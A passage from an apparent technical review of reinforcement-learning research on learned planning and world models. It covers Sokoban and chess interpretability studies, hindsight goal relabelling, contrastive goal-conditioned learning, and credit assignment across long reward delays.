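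| Layer changed | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied widely between sets of random weights, but all six averages were well below those for the real probes. The arrows in the network's memory also changed to show the long route, so the intervention seems to have altered the plan instead of just disrupting the agent's movements.

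Interventions could also improve the agent's play. In another set of 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor the agent needs. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time, but solved most of them after standing still for a few steps. Adding the right arrows to its memory also let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

Plans appeared early in training. Over the first 50 million of 250 million steps, versions of the network with more readable plans also gained more from extra time. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a DRC that runs only one tick per move, and preliminary evidence of them in a 24-block network without memory. In that network, box routes became clearer over roughly the first ten layers. Planning therefore doesn't require repeated ticks. However, all these networks preserve the layout of the board, which suits a game where each square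 affects its neighbours. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### A stricter test, and pauses for thought

Bush and colleagues steered the agent in hand-made levels. Working at the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran stricter tests on the hardest standard levels, using a DRC trained for two billion steps. They made the smallest change to the activity $h$ that raised a probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

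$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

where $p$ is the probe's list of weights for the desired answer. They then measured how often the agent's behaviour changed to match.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Changes that altered behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2% | 5.5% |
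| Next target to be filled | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but changing what it read almost never changed what the agent did. Only changes to the box routes had a strong effect. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent usually ignored a new direction that would have trapped the box. When they counted an intervention as successful if it worked for any of the three alternative directions without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5% for the box's direction, compared with 20.7% for the agent's. Bush and colleagues steered the agent far more reliably, probably because they changed several squares at once in levels with two clear routes, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square.

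The box probe could predict more than 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Making the agent stand still for six steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. In the levels it could solve only with this extra time, the agent had been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The agent also gave itself extra time to plan. It often walked in a circle near the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans were less accurate at the start of these circles than at comparable moments in other levels (51% against 68%), and they improved 60% faster per step while it circled. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles.

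This behaviour makes sense given the rewards. Six extra steps reduce the reward by 0.6, while a 4.7-percentage-point increase in the success rate adds about 0.47 on average, because finishing a level earns 10. Pausing in every level would roughly break even at best, so it helps only where the plan needs more work. Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with an action for standing still that had a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while its total pausing time stayed roughly constant.

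They found little evidence of search in a stricter sense, which they define as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the benefit of extra time did not match the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. They have low confidence in this negative result because the network might search in some other way.

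### A transition model in the weights

A later study of a Sokoban network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly explains how the connections between squares produce a plan. Each number the network stores for a square belongs to a *channel*, which covers the whole board. Some channels hold planned pushes in one direction. For example, a high value on a square in the "right" channel means that the plan includes pushing a box right from that square.

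A small grid of weights, called a *kernel*, determines how the values in one area affect nearby squares. The kernels that connect these channels encode how each action changes a position. A box pushed right lands one square to the right, so the corresponding kernel extends the route one square that way. Other kernels extend routes backward from the goals. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as part of a learned transition model. The network therefore has an implicit world model by the definition used here. The evidence comes from its internal workings, not just from predictions an observer could recover from its choices.

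Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. According to the 2026 conference version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, these values spread back along a blocked route, delete its last few steps and let an alternative route emerge. The paper calls this a form of backtracking.

Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one applies the definition by Hubinger and colleagues. The network builds routes, rejects some that can't work and acts on what remains, which is close to search. But the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective for ranking options. The kernels check whether a route is possible, and the target squares mark where routes should end, but no one has yet found a score inside the network that ranks complete plans. The network is good evidence that model-free training can produce decision-time planning, but weaker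 evidence that it can produce a full mesa-optimizer.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The maze agents described earlier formed maps with the help of predictive losses. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents without these losses. The agents sensed only their own motion and had to reach a point at a given distance and direction from the start. They used standard fully connected and recurrent networks, with no component designed for mapping.

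The agents reached the goal in about 95% of attempts in buildings that were new to them. They followed walls, detected collisions and took shortcuts, and their memory retained information from about 1,000 earlier steps. Wijmans and colleagues recovered a map of the surroundings from this memory. The map omitted detours the agent had made while exploring.

This suggests that a network can learn to build a map when it needs one to earn reward, even if it isn't trained to predict what it will sense next. But the evidence of planning is weaker than in Sokoban. A layout of the walls is mainly a state map, and an agent can take a shortcut by tracking the goal's direction without comparing routes. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in another group of model-free recurrent agents, which search for food in a world with predators. That result also rests on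 patterns in behaviour and network activity, so these agents too may be navigating without comparing routes.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network stores separate activity for each square of the board, so they could test whether the activity for the squares of future moves affects its choice of the current move.

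Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*, which replaces the activity at one place in the network with the activity that a different board position produces there, and measures how much the output changes. Replacing the activity on the target squares of future moves had an unusually large effect. They also found parts of the network that pass information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

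The researchers chose puzzles with a single best line of play that are hard to solve without looking ahead. The findings therefore show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that look-ahead varies greatly between positions. In some, the network processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and it appears to consider several lines of play.

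Even when look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the right move appears in the network's middle layers but is lost before the output. The paper concludes that learned preferences override look-ahead in these puzzles. When an intervention fails to change behaviour, the network might therefore still have a plan that another process has overridden.

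### How sparse the rewards were

None of these networks learned from a bare reward at the end of an attempt.

| Network | Cost per step | Signals along the way | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Guez and colleagues; Bush and colleagues | 0.01 | +1 for each box placed on a target, −1 for each box removed | +10 for finishing |
| Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | 0.1 | The same | +10 for finishing |
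| Blind navigation, as agents usually train for this task | Small | Reward for each reduction in distance to the goal | Reward for arriving |
| Leela Chess Zero | None | Targets for its policy from search at every position | Win, draw or loss |

Sokoban's reward isn't sparse by the definition used here, because the penalty for each step makes the reward almost never zero. The penalty is the same for every move, so it gives the agent little information about which move to make. The box rewards are more informative, and a successful agent typically earns one every seven or eight moves, since half of the training levels can be solved in 30 moves or fewer.

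Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on many more. They suggest that a large set of levels acts as a natural curriculum, in which easier levels prepare the agent for harder ones. The variety of levels therefore helped the agent find reward, as well as making memorised solutions useless.

Box rewards alone would not make planning worthwhile. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns 1 immediately, even if it makes the level unsolvable. With the discount factor of 0.97 that both Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues used, the reward of 10 for finishing the level 20 moves later is worth $10 \times 0.97^{20}$, or about 5.4, so an agent that can foresee the problem does better by waiting. Most likely, the box rewards got learning started, while the larger, later reward favoured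 foresight.

The chess result is even weaker evidence about sparse rewards, because the network may have learned to look ahead partly by imitating the search that supplied its targets. In blind navigation, the usual distance reward gives the agent feedback at nearly every step, so a map that forms under it is weak evidence about what an agent would learn if it were rewarded only for arriving.

None of these studies keeps the network and the task fixed while changing only how often reward arrives. The closest is the Sokoban experiment that reduced the penalty for standing still. Guez and colleagues instead trained different networks on the same levels with the same reward. The recurrent network without a grid did not benefit from extra time, so the same reward did not lead every network to plan.

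### The same network under several rewards

A direct test would train the DRC on the same 900,000 levels under several reward schedules. The schedules should share the same best policy, because otherwise differences inside the networks might only reflect different goals. The standard box reward doesn't meet this condition. An agent keeps the reward for three boxes even if it has made the fourth impossible to place, so in some levels it could get more reward by placing only three.

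*Potential-based shaping* avoids the problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which measures progress, and adds to each move the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of $T$ moves, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is always zero at the end of an attempt, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. The extra reward then provides more frequent feedback without changing which policy is best. Three schedules would cover a useful range:

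- **Finish only:** 10 for solving the level and nothing else.
- **Boxes:** the same reward plus shaping, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential.
- **Distance:** the same reward plus shaping, with a potential that rises as boxes get closer to their nearest targets.

Networks rewarded only for finishing a level might never solve one, so every network could start with the same easy levels, such as one box next to one target. Researchers would need to run each reward schedule several times and report the failed runs too, since a few lucky successes could be misleading.

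The researchers should then compare networks that solve the same share of unseen levels, say 90%. Networks rewarded only for finishing would probably take longer to reach that share, and plans may become clearer with training regardless of the reward. A second comparison at equal training time would help separate the effect of the reward from that of longer training.

The researchers could apply existing measurements to each network by training new box-direction probes, repeating the interventions on the same levels and counting how many more levels the network solves after standing still. The interventions would matter most, because a probe can also score well on a network that merely reacts in predictable ways.

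If sparse reward selects for planning, the finish-only networks should respond more strongly to changes in their plans and gain more from extra time than equally successful networks with shaping. If all the successful networks plan equally well, the puzzles determine whether planning appears, and the reward schedule affects how soon. Repeating the experiment with 1,000 levels instead of 900,000 would test the claim by Hubinger and colleagues that variety favours learned search. If the results differed more between the two sets of levels than between the reward schedules, that would suggest that variety matters more than the rarity of reward.

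## Experiments with relabelled goals and goal-conditioned values

An agent rewarded only for finishing a Sokoban level may never finish one, but every failed attempt leaves the boxes in some position. If the agent takes its goal as an input, a designer can store the attempt as a success at reaching that position. This *relabelling* lets the agent learn from nearly every attempt. It also trains values that predict which states the agent can reach. This raises the question of whether those values amount to a world model.

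### Storing a failure as a success

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains goal relabelling with the example of a hockey player who misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it.

To use such lessons, an agent needs values for many goals. An ordinary action value $q(s,a)$ assumes one fixed goal. A *universal value function*, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015, takes the goal as a further input, so a single network estimates $Q(s,a,g)$ for every goal $g$. Hindsight experience replay trains such a network in four steps:

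1. The agent receives a goal and makes an attempt at it.
2. The algorithm stores every move with that goal and the reward it earned.
3. It picks one or more states that the agent did reach, such as the last one, and stores the same moves again as an attempt at those states, with the rewards recalculated.
4. It trains the network on a random sample of both sets of records.

The third step is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The learning method must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose, as Q-learning can. The designer must also supply a rule for calculating the reward for any goal and a rule for identifying the goal that a state achieves. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists both rules among the method's assumptions.

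### Flipping bits

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has $n$ moves to match a random target. The reward is −1 at every step until the row matches, so a failed attempt does not show which moves were good.

Suppose the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1111. The agent flips the first bit, the third, the first again and then the second, which ends the attempt at 0110. The agent learns nothing useful from this attempt if the goal stays 1111, but if the goal is relabelled as 0110, it can learn that flipping the second bit of 0010 reaches the goal.

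DQN without relabelling solved the task only up to 13 bits. A 13-bit row has 8,192 possible states, and a random attempt visits at most 14 of them, so it finds the target no more than once in about 585 attempts. With relabelling, DQN easily solved rows of up to 50 bits, where a random attempt would succeed at most once in 22 trillion. Fifty was the largest size reported, so the experiment doesn't show where relabelling stops working. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that an exploration bonus would not help, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to search.

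Other learning methods show a similar pattern. In *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), policy-gradient agents learned the 8-bit task without relabelling, but relabelling was important at 16 bits. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios et al., 2025) added relabelling to AlphaZero, which searches before each move. Despite this search, the agent struggled to learn from sparse reward when it had too few relabelled samples, and training became less stable when it had too many.

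Even ten million attempts at the 50-bit task would visit fewer than one in two million of its states. The network must therefore have generalised, probably by learning to flip any bit that differs from the target. That rule works for every goal and needs no look-ahead, so success at bit-flipping is not evidence of planning.

Relabelling also depends on goals resembling one another. In a lock where the right move varies from state to state, it would teach the agent to return to states it had already reached, but not what to do beyond them. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) argues more generally that relabelling leads to exploration only if the agent generalises from achieved goals to desired ones, which is unreliable across tasks.

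### Pushing, sliding and lifting

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. They used DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, and adding a count-based exploration bonus led to some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

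The best replacement goals were four or eight states from later in the same attempt, and only this choice nearly solved the sliding task. States drawn at random from all of training did worse. The lifting task also needed half of the training attempts to begin with the box already in the gripper, though Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could drop this if some of the targets were on the table.

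The trained lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials on a physical robot. After retraining with noise added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

### Why a value contains a prediction

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is at goal $g$, and 0 elsewhere. Its expected discounted reward is then a sum of probabilities, because the average of a quantity that is either 1 or 0 is the chance that it is 1. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1:

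$$Q_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1}\, P(s_{t+k}=g \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

The value for a goal $g$ is the probability of finding the agent at $g$ at a random future moment, with nearer moments more likely to be picked. If $g$ is the key's location and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that reaches the key in exactly three moves and stays there has a value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

If $\gamma = 0$, only the first term remains:

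$$Q_g(s,a) = P(s_{t+1}=g \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

This is the transition probability. If turning the key opens a stiff lock with probability 0.3, the value of turning it for the goal "door open" is 0.3. Larger discount factors extend the prediction over more steps, but the prediction then also depends on what the agent does after its first action. If the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal, the values are essentially a successor representation that also depends on the first action.

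### Learning values by recognising the future

Because these values are probabilities, a network can learn them without any reward. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) trained a classifier to distinguish an agent's future states from other states, then converted its outputs into probabilities. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed this into a family of methods called *contrastive reinforcement learning*.

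In the main version, one network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns a possible future state into a list $\psi(g)$. The product $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)$ is a score. Training raises the score for states that did follow the action in a stored attempt and lowers it for states taken from elsewhere in the data. The ideal score is

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

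where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the discounted probability that $g$ follows the action and $p(g)$ is how common $g$ is among future states in general. If the key follows a step to the left with probability 0.2, but makes up only 0.02 of future states overall, the score is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores for its current goal. Since $p(g)$ is the same for every action, it doesn't affect the choice.

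Every stored attempt therefore supplies examples, whether or not it reached its intended goal. In a task that required a robot arm to move an object between bins, the contrastive method was the only one tested that succeeded when agents received object positions directly. With camera images, it succeeded less than half the time, while the other methods made no progress. Adding image reconstruction to an ordinary relabelling agent helped less than switching to the contrastive method.

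### One distant goal and no reward

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, made exploration much harder by giving a contrastive agent the same distant goal in every attempt, such as a peg inside a hole. They provided no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. They expected this to fail because the values for that goal should be meaningless before the first success.

| Task | Random attempts, none successful | Average attempts before the agent's first success |
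|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Cross a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

Before it first succeeded, the arm learned to move to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. The agent also did better than one that practised on easy, medium and hard goals designed by people.

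The agent used the single goal only to collect data. The network still trained on the many other states the agent had reached along the way, and performance fell when Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the distant goal alone. The method also no longer worked well when they replaced the value function's two lists of numbers with a single network that took the state, action and goal together.

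*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) offers an explanation. It shows that, under an assumption about the learned representations, the policy maximises an implicit reward for visiting states whose representations resemble the goal's. At the start of training, every state's representation resembles the goal's. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, training makes their representations less similar to the goal's, so unvisited states become more attractive. After the agent reaches the goal, the representations of states along its route become more similar to the goal's. The process resembles R-max's optimism about untried actions.

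Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced this behaviour without neural networks on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-stacking puzzle. They stored a list of numbers for each state and gave the agent the true effects of its actions. When they instead stored a separate similarity for each pair of states, learning took about 100 times as many samples. The exploration therefore came largely from states sharing a limited set of features, so that learning about one state changed the estimates for others.

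Their interventions suggest that the agent wasn't planning a route to the real goal. When they gave one patch of a four-room maze the goal's representation, the agent often detoured through that patch, even on attempts that reached the real goal. Partly trained agents that started near the goal headed for the closest region that resembled it, even if a shorter path led to the goal itself.

### Very deep networks

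Most reinforcement-learning networks have only two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. Networks of up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times as high as four-layer ones on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times as high in long mazes, and more than 50 times as high on some tasks with a simulated human body. The gains often came in jumps as layers were added. With four layers the simulated human threw itself toward the goal, with 16 it walked, and with 256 it could get over a wall.

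In one maze, the agent has to move away from the goal to get around a wall. The four-layer network's values mostly followed straight-line distance to the goal, so they were high near the start even though the wall blocked the way. The 64-layer network's values followed the route through the maze. This is evidence that the deeper network had learned how the maze's places connect, though it comes from a plot of the values, not an intervention.

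Better exploration explained only part of the gain. Wang and colleagues had one network collect data while a deep and a shallow network learned from that data without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow, so extra depth could not make up for places missing from the data.

In another test, they trained agents on starts and goals no more than 3 units apart, then set goals up to 6 units away. Four-layer networks reached only the easiest of these goals, while 64-layer networks sometimes reached the hardest, so the deeper networks could, to some extent, combine short journeys into longer ones. However, depth helped little when agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, and it did not help agents that combined relabelling with temporal-difference learning.

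### Searching over learned distances

If the agent pays a penalty of 1 per move until it reaches the goal, and there is no discount, the best achievable value is minus the number of moves needed:

$$V(s,g) = -d(s,g)$$

In *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019), an agent uses these distances to plan. It treats its past observations as points on a graph and connects two points if the estimated distance between them is short. A standard algorithm finds the shortest path, and the agent follows its goal-conditioned policy from one point to the next.

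The experiment compared the same policy with and without this search. In simple two-dimensional mazes, the policy alone reached nearby goals but failed on distant ones, while with search it reached goals more than 100 steps away. In houses that the agent had not trained in, it first received 1,000 observations from random exploration. It then reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away with search, compared with less than 20% without. For goals 20 steps away, it reached 40% with search and nearly none without.

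The values therefore contained information that the policy did not use. Suppose the network correctly estimates 5 moves from the bed to the hall and 6 from the hall to the kitchen. The kitchen is then at most 11 moves from the bed, but the policy relies on the network's direct estimate for that journey, which may be far off. Search instead calculates the distance by adding the two shorter ones.

If the network wrongly estimates that two distant rooms are two moves apart, the search will choose a path through this false connection, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a *wormhole*. Averaging the distances estimated by several networks, or using the longest of them, raised success by 10 to 20% for goals at least ten steps away.

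### How much of a world model the values contain

With accurate values for every goal, an observer could work out the transition probabilities even if $\gamma$ is well above zero. After one move the agent is either at the goal or somewhere with its own value for that goal, so

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}(s'=g) + \gamma\,V_g(s')\big]$$

In a room with 20 states, the values for the 20 possible goals give 20 equations for each action's 20 unknown next-state probabilities. If the equations are independent, as they always are when one policy produced all the values, they have a single solution, so the agent has an implicit world model by the definition used here. This calculation needs the values themselves, whereas the theorems about many-goal agents recover a model from choices alone. Values for one goal give only one equation for each action, so an agent with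 a single sparse reward need not have such a model.

In practice, the recovered model could be poor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next step contributes only one hundredth of the total weight, so an error of 0.001 in a value can correspond to an error of 0.1 in a transition probability. A network can therefore be accurate enough to choose good actions but not to predict their immediate results.

A single value also can't distinguish a late arrival from an uncertain one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching the key for certain in three moves and staying there is worth 0.81, the same as an 81% chance of reaching it in one move and staying, with no chance later. To predict where an action leads, the agent would have to compare its values for many possible goals. If someone blocks a corridor, the values remain wrong until the agent relearns them or searches a corrected graph.

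Some researchers use goal-conditioned values directly as models. In *Temporal Difference Models*, Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018) trained these values with model-free methods, then used them for model-based control.

### When outcomes are partly luck

Relabelling is safest when the same action always has the same result. If chance plays a part, relabelling can store lucky outcomes as successes while leaving out most of the unlucky ones.

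Suppose a button in the room carries the agent to the door with probability 0.1 and to a far corner with probability 0.9. Walking reaches the door with probability 0.6. The agent presses the button 1,000 times, 980 times when it wants the corner and 20 times when it wants the door. It also walks 1,000 times, always aiming for the door. The algorithm stores each attempt once with its original goal and once with the place reached. On average, the records for the goal "door" are:

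| Action | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 2 original + 100 relabelled | 18 | 85% | 10% |
| Walking | 600 original + 600 relabelled | 400 | 75% | 60% |

A network trained on these records would prefer the button, because the 882 presses that were aimed at the corner and ended there count as successes for the corner but not as failures for the door. The usual contrastive method avoids this particular mistake because it compares how often the door follows each action across all the attempts.

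A subtler problem is that the score depends on what the agent did after the action, when it may have been pursuing a different goal. Eysenbach and colleagues had to add a filter to prove that contrastive reinforcement learning improves the policy. The filter discards stretches of an attempt that the agent would have been much more or less likely to produce if it had been aiming for the state it reached. The filter sometimes made results worse in practice, so they left it out of their main experiments.

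### The reward or the achieved goals

The robot-arm experiments used the same sparse reward with and without relabelling, so DDPG's improvement from failure to near-perfect success came from adding achieved goals. The contrastive agents learned without any reward. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that relabelling also helped a simulated running robot that already received frequent reward, so its benefits are not specific to sparse reward.

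Another result from Andrychowicz and colleagues could support the use of sparse reward. When they instead tried several rewards based on the object's distance from the target, DDPG failed on all three tasks, even with relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, apparently because clumsy pushes reduced its reward. A sparse reward at least doesn't penalize the agent for experimenting. A distant goal can also guide exploration, as it did for Liu and colleagues' agents.

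But a distant goal was not enough by itself. Liu and colleagues gave SAC, the model-free method from the pole-balancing comparison, the same goals and a sparse reward, and it rarely reached them. Neither relabelling nor a dense reward fixed this, so the contrastive way of learning from achieved goals was crucial.

That method trains a network to recognise which states follow which actions. This is a prediction task, even though no component outputs the next state. When a deep contrastive network's values follow the layout of a maze, the most likely cause is this predictive training on thousands of achieved goals. We can therefore learn little from the result about whether a sparse reward would have produced the same knowledge without that training.

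## Experiments on assigning credit across long delays

An agent that receives a delayed reward has to work out which of its earlier actions contributed to it. A planner could help, because an agent that predicts the effects of its actions can see why it needed to do something early on, such as pick up a key. But researchers have also assigned credit across hundreds of steps without giving the agent a planner.

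### Apples between the key and the door

The usual test, Key-to-Door, puts a distraction between an action and its reward. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the agent first spends 15 steps in a room with a key, and picking up the key earns no reward. It then spends 60 steps in a second room, where each apple it picks up earns a reward of 1. In the last room, it has 10 steps to open a door for a reward of 5, and the door opens only if the agent has the key. An agent acting randomly sometimes picks up the key, so the main difficulty is credit assignment.

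In the earlier calculation, one-step temporal-difference learning passed value back one step per success because each update replaced the old value completely. In practice, updates are smaller. If each one moves the old value a tenth of the way to the new one, a state 70 moves before the door needs about 700 successes to reach half its correct value. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) gives a more pessimistic result for its setting, in which the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay.

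Credit assignment can also fail when different states look alike. If the apple room looks the same with and without the key, an agent with no memory of the key gives the room a single average value, so picking up the key appears to make no difference.

Longer returns avoid both problems. An *n-step return* adds up $n$ actual rewards before relying on a learned value:

$$G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

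With $n=10$, value moves back ten steps per success. If $n$ covers the rest of the attempt, value reaches the key after one success, but the return then includes all the apples. If the door is worth 10 and the apple total has a standard deviation of 5, two attempts with the key and two without are enough for the expected difference in return to be twice its standard error. If the standard deviation is 25, the agent needs 50 of each.

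Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, derive a similar relation for policy gradients. The signal-to-noise ratio of an update $\Delta\theta$ is approximately

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}\big[\sum_{t \in \text{apples}} r_t\big]\, C(\theta) + \mathrm{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no apples}]}$$

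where $C(\theta)$ does not depend on reward. Their experiments agree with the formula. They trained an agent with an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory, and did not discount its rewards. It solved Key-to-Door when the apple rewards varied little and got worse as they varied more. The delay was the same, so noise was a large part of the problem.

Discounting reduces the noise, but it also shrinks the distant reward. With $\gamma = 0.96$, a reward 450 steps away is discounted to about a hundred-millionth of its value.

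### Paying the reward early

RUDDER moves the reward to the actions that made it likely. Ideally, each step earns the change in expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t] = q(s_t,a_t) - q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

Ignoring the apples, suppose the expected return is 3 at the start, 9 once the agent has the key and 10 when it opens the door. The first step then earns 3, picking up the key earns 6 and opening the door earns 1. These rewards add up to the original 10, so the best policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy, but it leaves the original reward at the end, so the agent still has to propagate that reward back to earlier actions. With an ideal redistribution, the expected future reward is zero at every step, and the agent can judge an action by averaging its immediate reward.

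To approximate this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues train an LSTM to predict the total return at every step of a stored attempt, and use the differences between successive predictions as the new rewards. In one of their tests, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the task far faster than temporal-difference methods and reward shaping, and its advantage grew with the delay. In another test, where the agent had to defuse a time bomb, RUDDER also learned faster than Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method.

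The results on Atari were less clear. Across 52 games, RUDDER had a higher average score than PPO in 29 and a lower one in 23, though it did considerably better on a selected group of games with delayed rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes simpler successors. One gives every step an equal share of the return, and another learns a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return.

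Raposo and colleagues instead train a network to explain each reward by the states that came before it:

$$r_t \approx g(s_t)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c(s_k) + b(s_t)$$

The term $b(s_t)$ is the reward predicted from the current state alone, and $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate $g(s_t)$, between 0 and 1, sets how much earlier states count at step $t$. The state at the door is not enough to predict whether an attempt earns 5 or nothing, so the network learns a high $c$ for picking up the key. The agent then trains on $\alpha\,c(s_t)+\beta\,r_t$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights, so it receives the *synthetic return* $c(s_t)$ as soon as it has the key.

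IMPALA, a standard model-free agent, learned to collect the apples in Key-to-Door but not to fetch the key consistently. With synthetic returns it learned to do both, despite the 60-step apple phase between the key and the door. Raposo and colleagues also tested the method on the Atari game Skiing, where the penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end. Plain IMPALA failed, but with synthetic returns its best runs reached human level within 1.5 billion steps, while Agent57's best run had needed 43.5 billion. Results varied considerably between runs, however. The method also finds associations that may not be causal. If the agent always walks through a certain doorway after taking the key, the network could assign credit to the doorway.

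### Carrying value through memory

Temporal Value Transport (TVT), the method of Hung and colleagues, uses the agent's own memory to connect distant events. The agent stores a summary of every step and looks up old summaries when it predicts its return. At the door, a good prediction depends on whether the agent has the key, so the network learns to look up the moment when it could have taken it. TVT treats a strong lookup at time $t'$ as evidence that the remembered step $t$ mattered, and increases that step's reward:

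$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat V_{t'+1}$$

Here $w_{t'}[t]$ measures the lookup's attention to step $t$, $\hat V_{t'+1}$ is the value predicted one step after the lookup, and $\alpha$ controls how much of that value is credited to step $t$. The update skips recent steps, which ordinary discounted learning can handle.

In the main test, the agent had to find a coloured square, collect apples for 30 seconds (450 steps) and then choose the matching square. With TVT, the agent learned this task and a version with 60 seconds of apples. Without TVT, the same agent never learned to look for the square, and neither did two simpler agents. On ordinary tasks, the agent usually did about as well with TVT as without it, but it did slightly worse on one, because irrelevant lookups can also send value back.

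Some of the resulting behaviour resembles deliberate exploration. In one task, the first room contained three objects. Touching an object earned no immediate reward but revealed whether it would be good or bad to collect later. The TVT agent learned to search the places where objects could be and usually touched all three, while the agent without TVT touched about one. In another task, the agent had to fetch a key, then much later open a door to see which colour to choose at the end. TVT's predicted value rose at both steps, as if they were subgoals.

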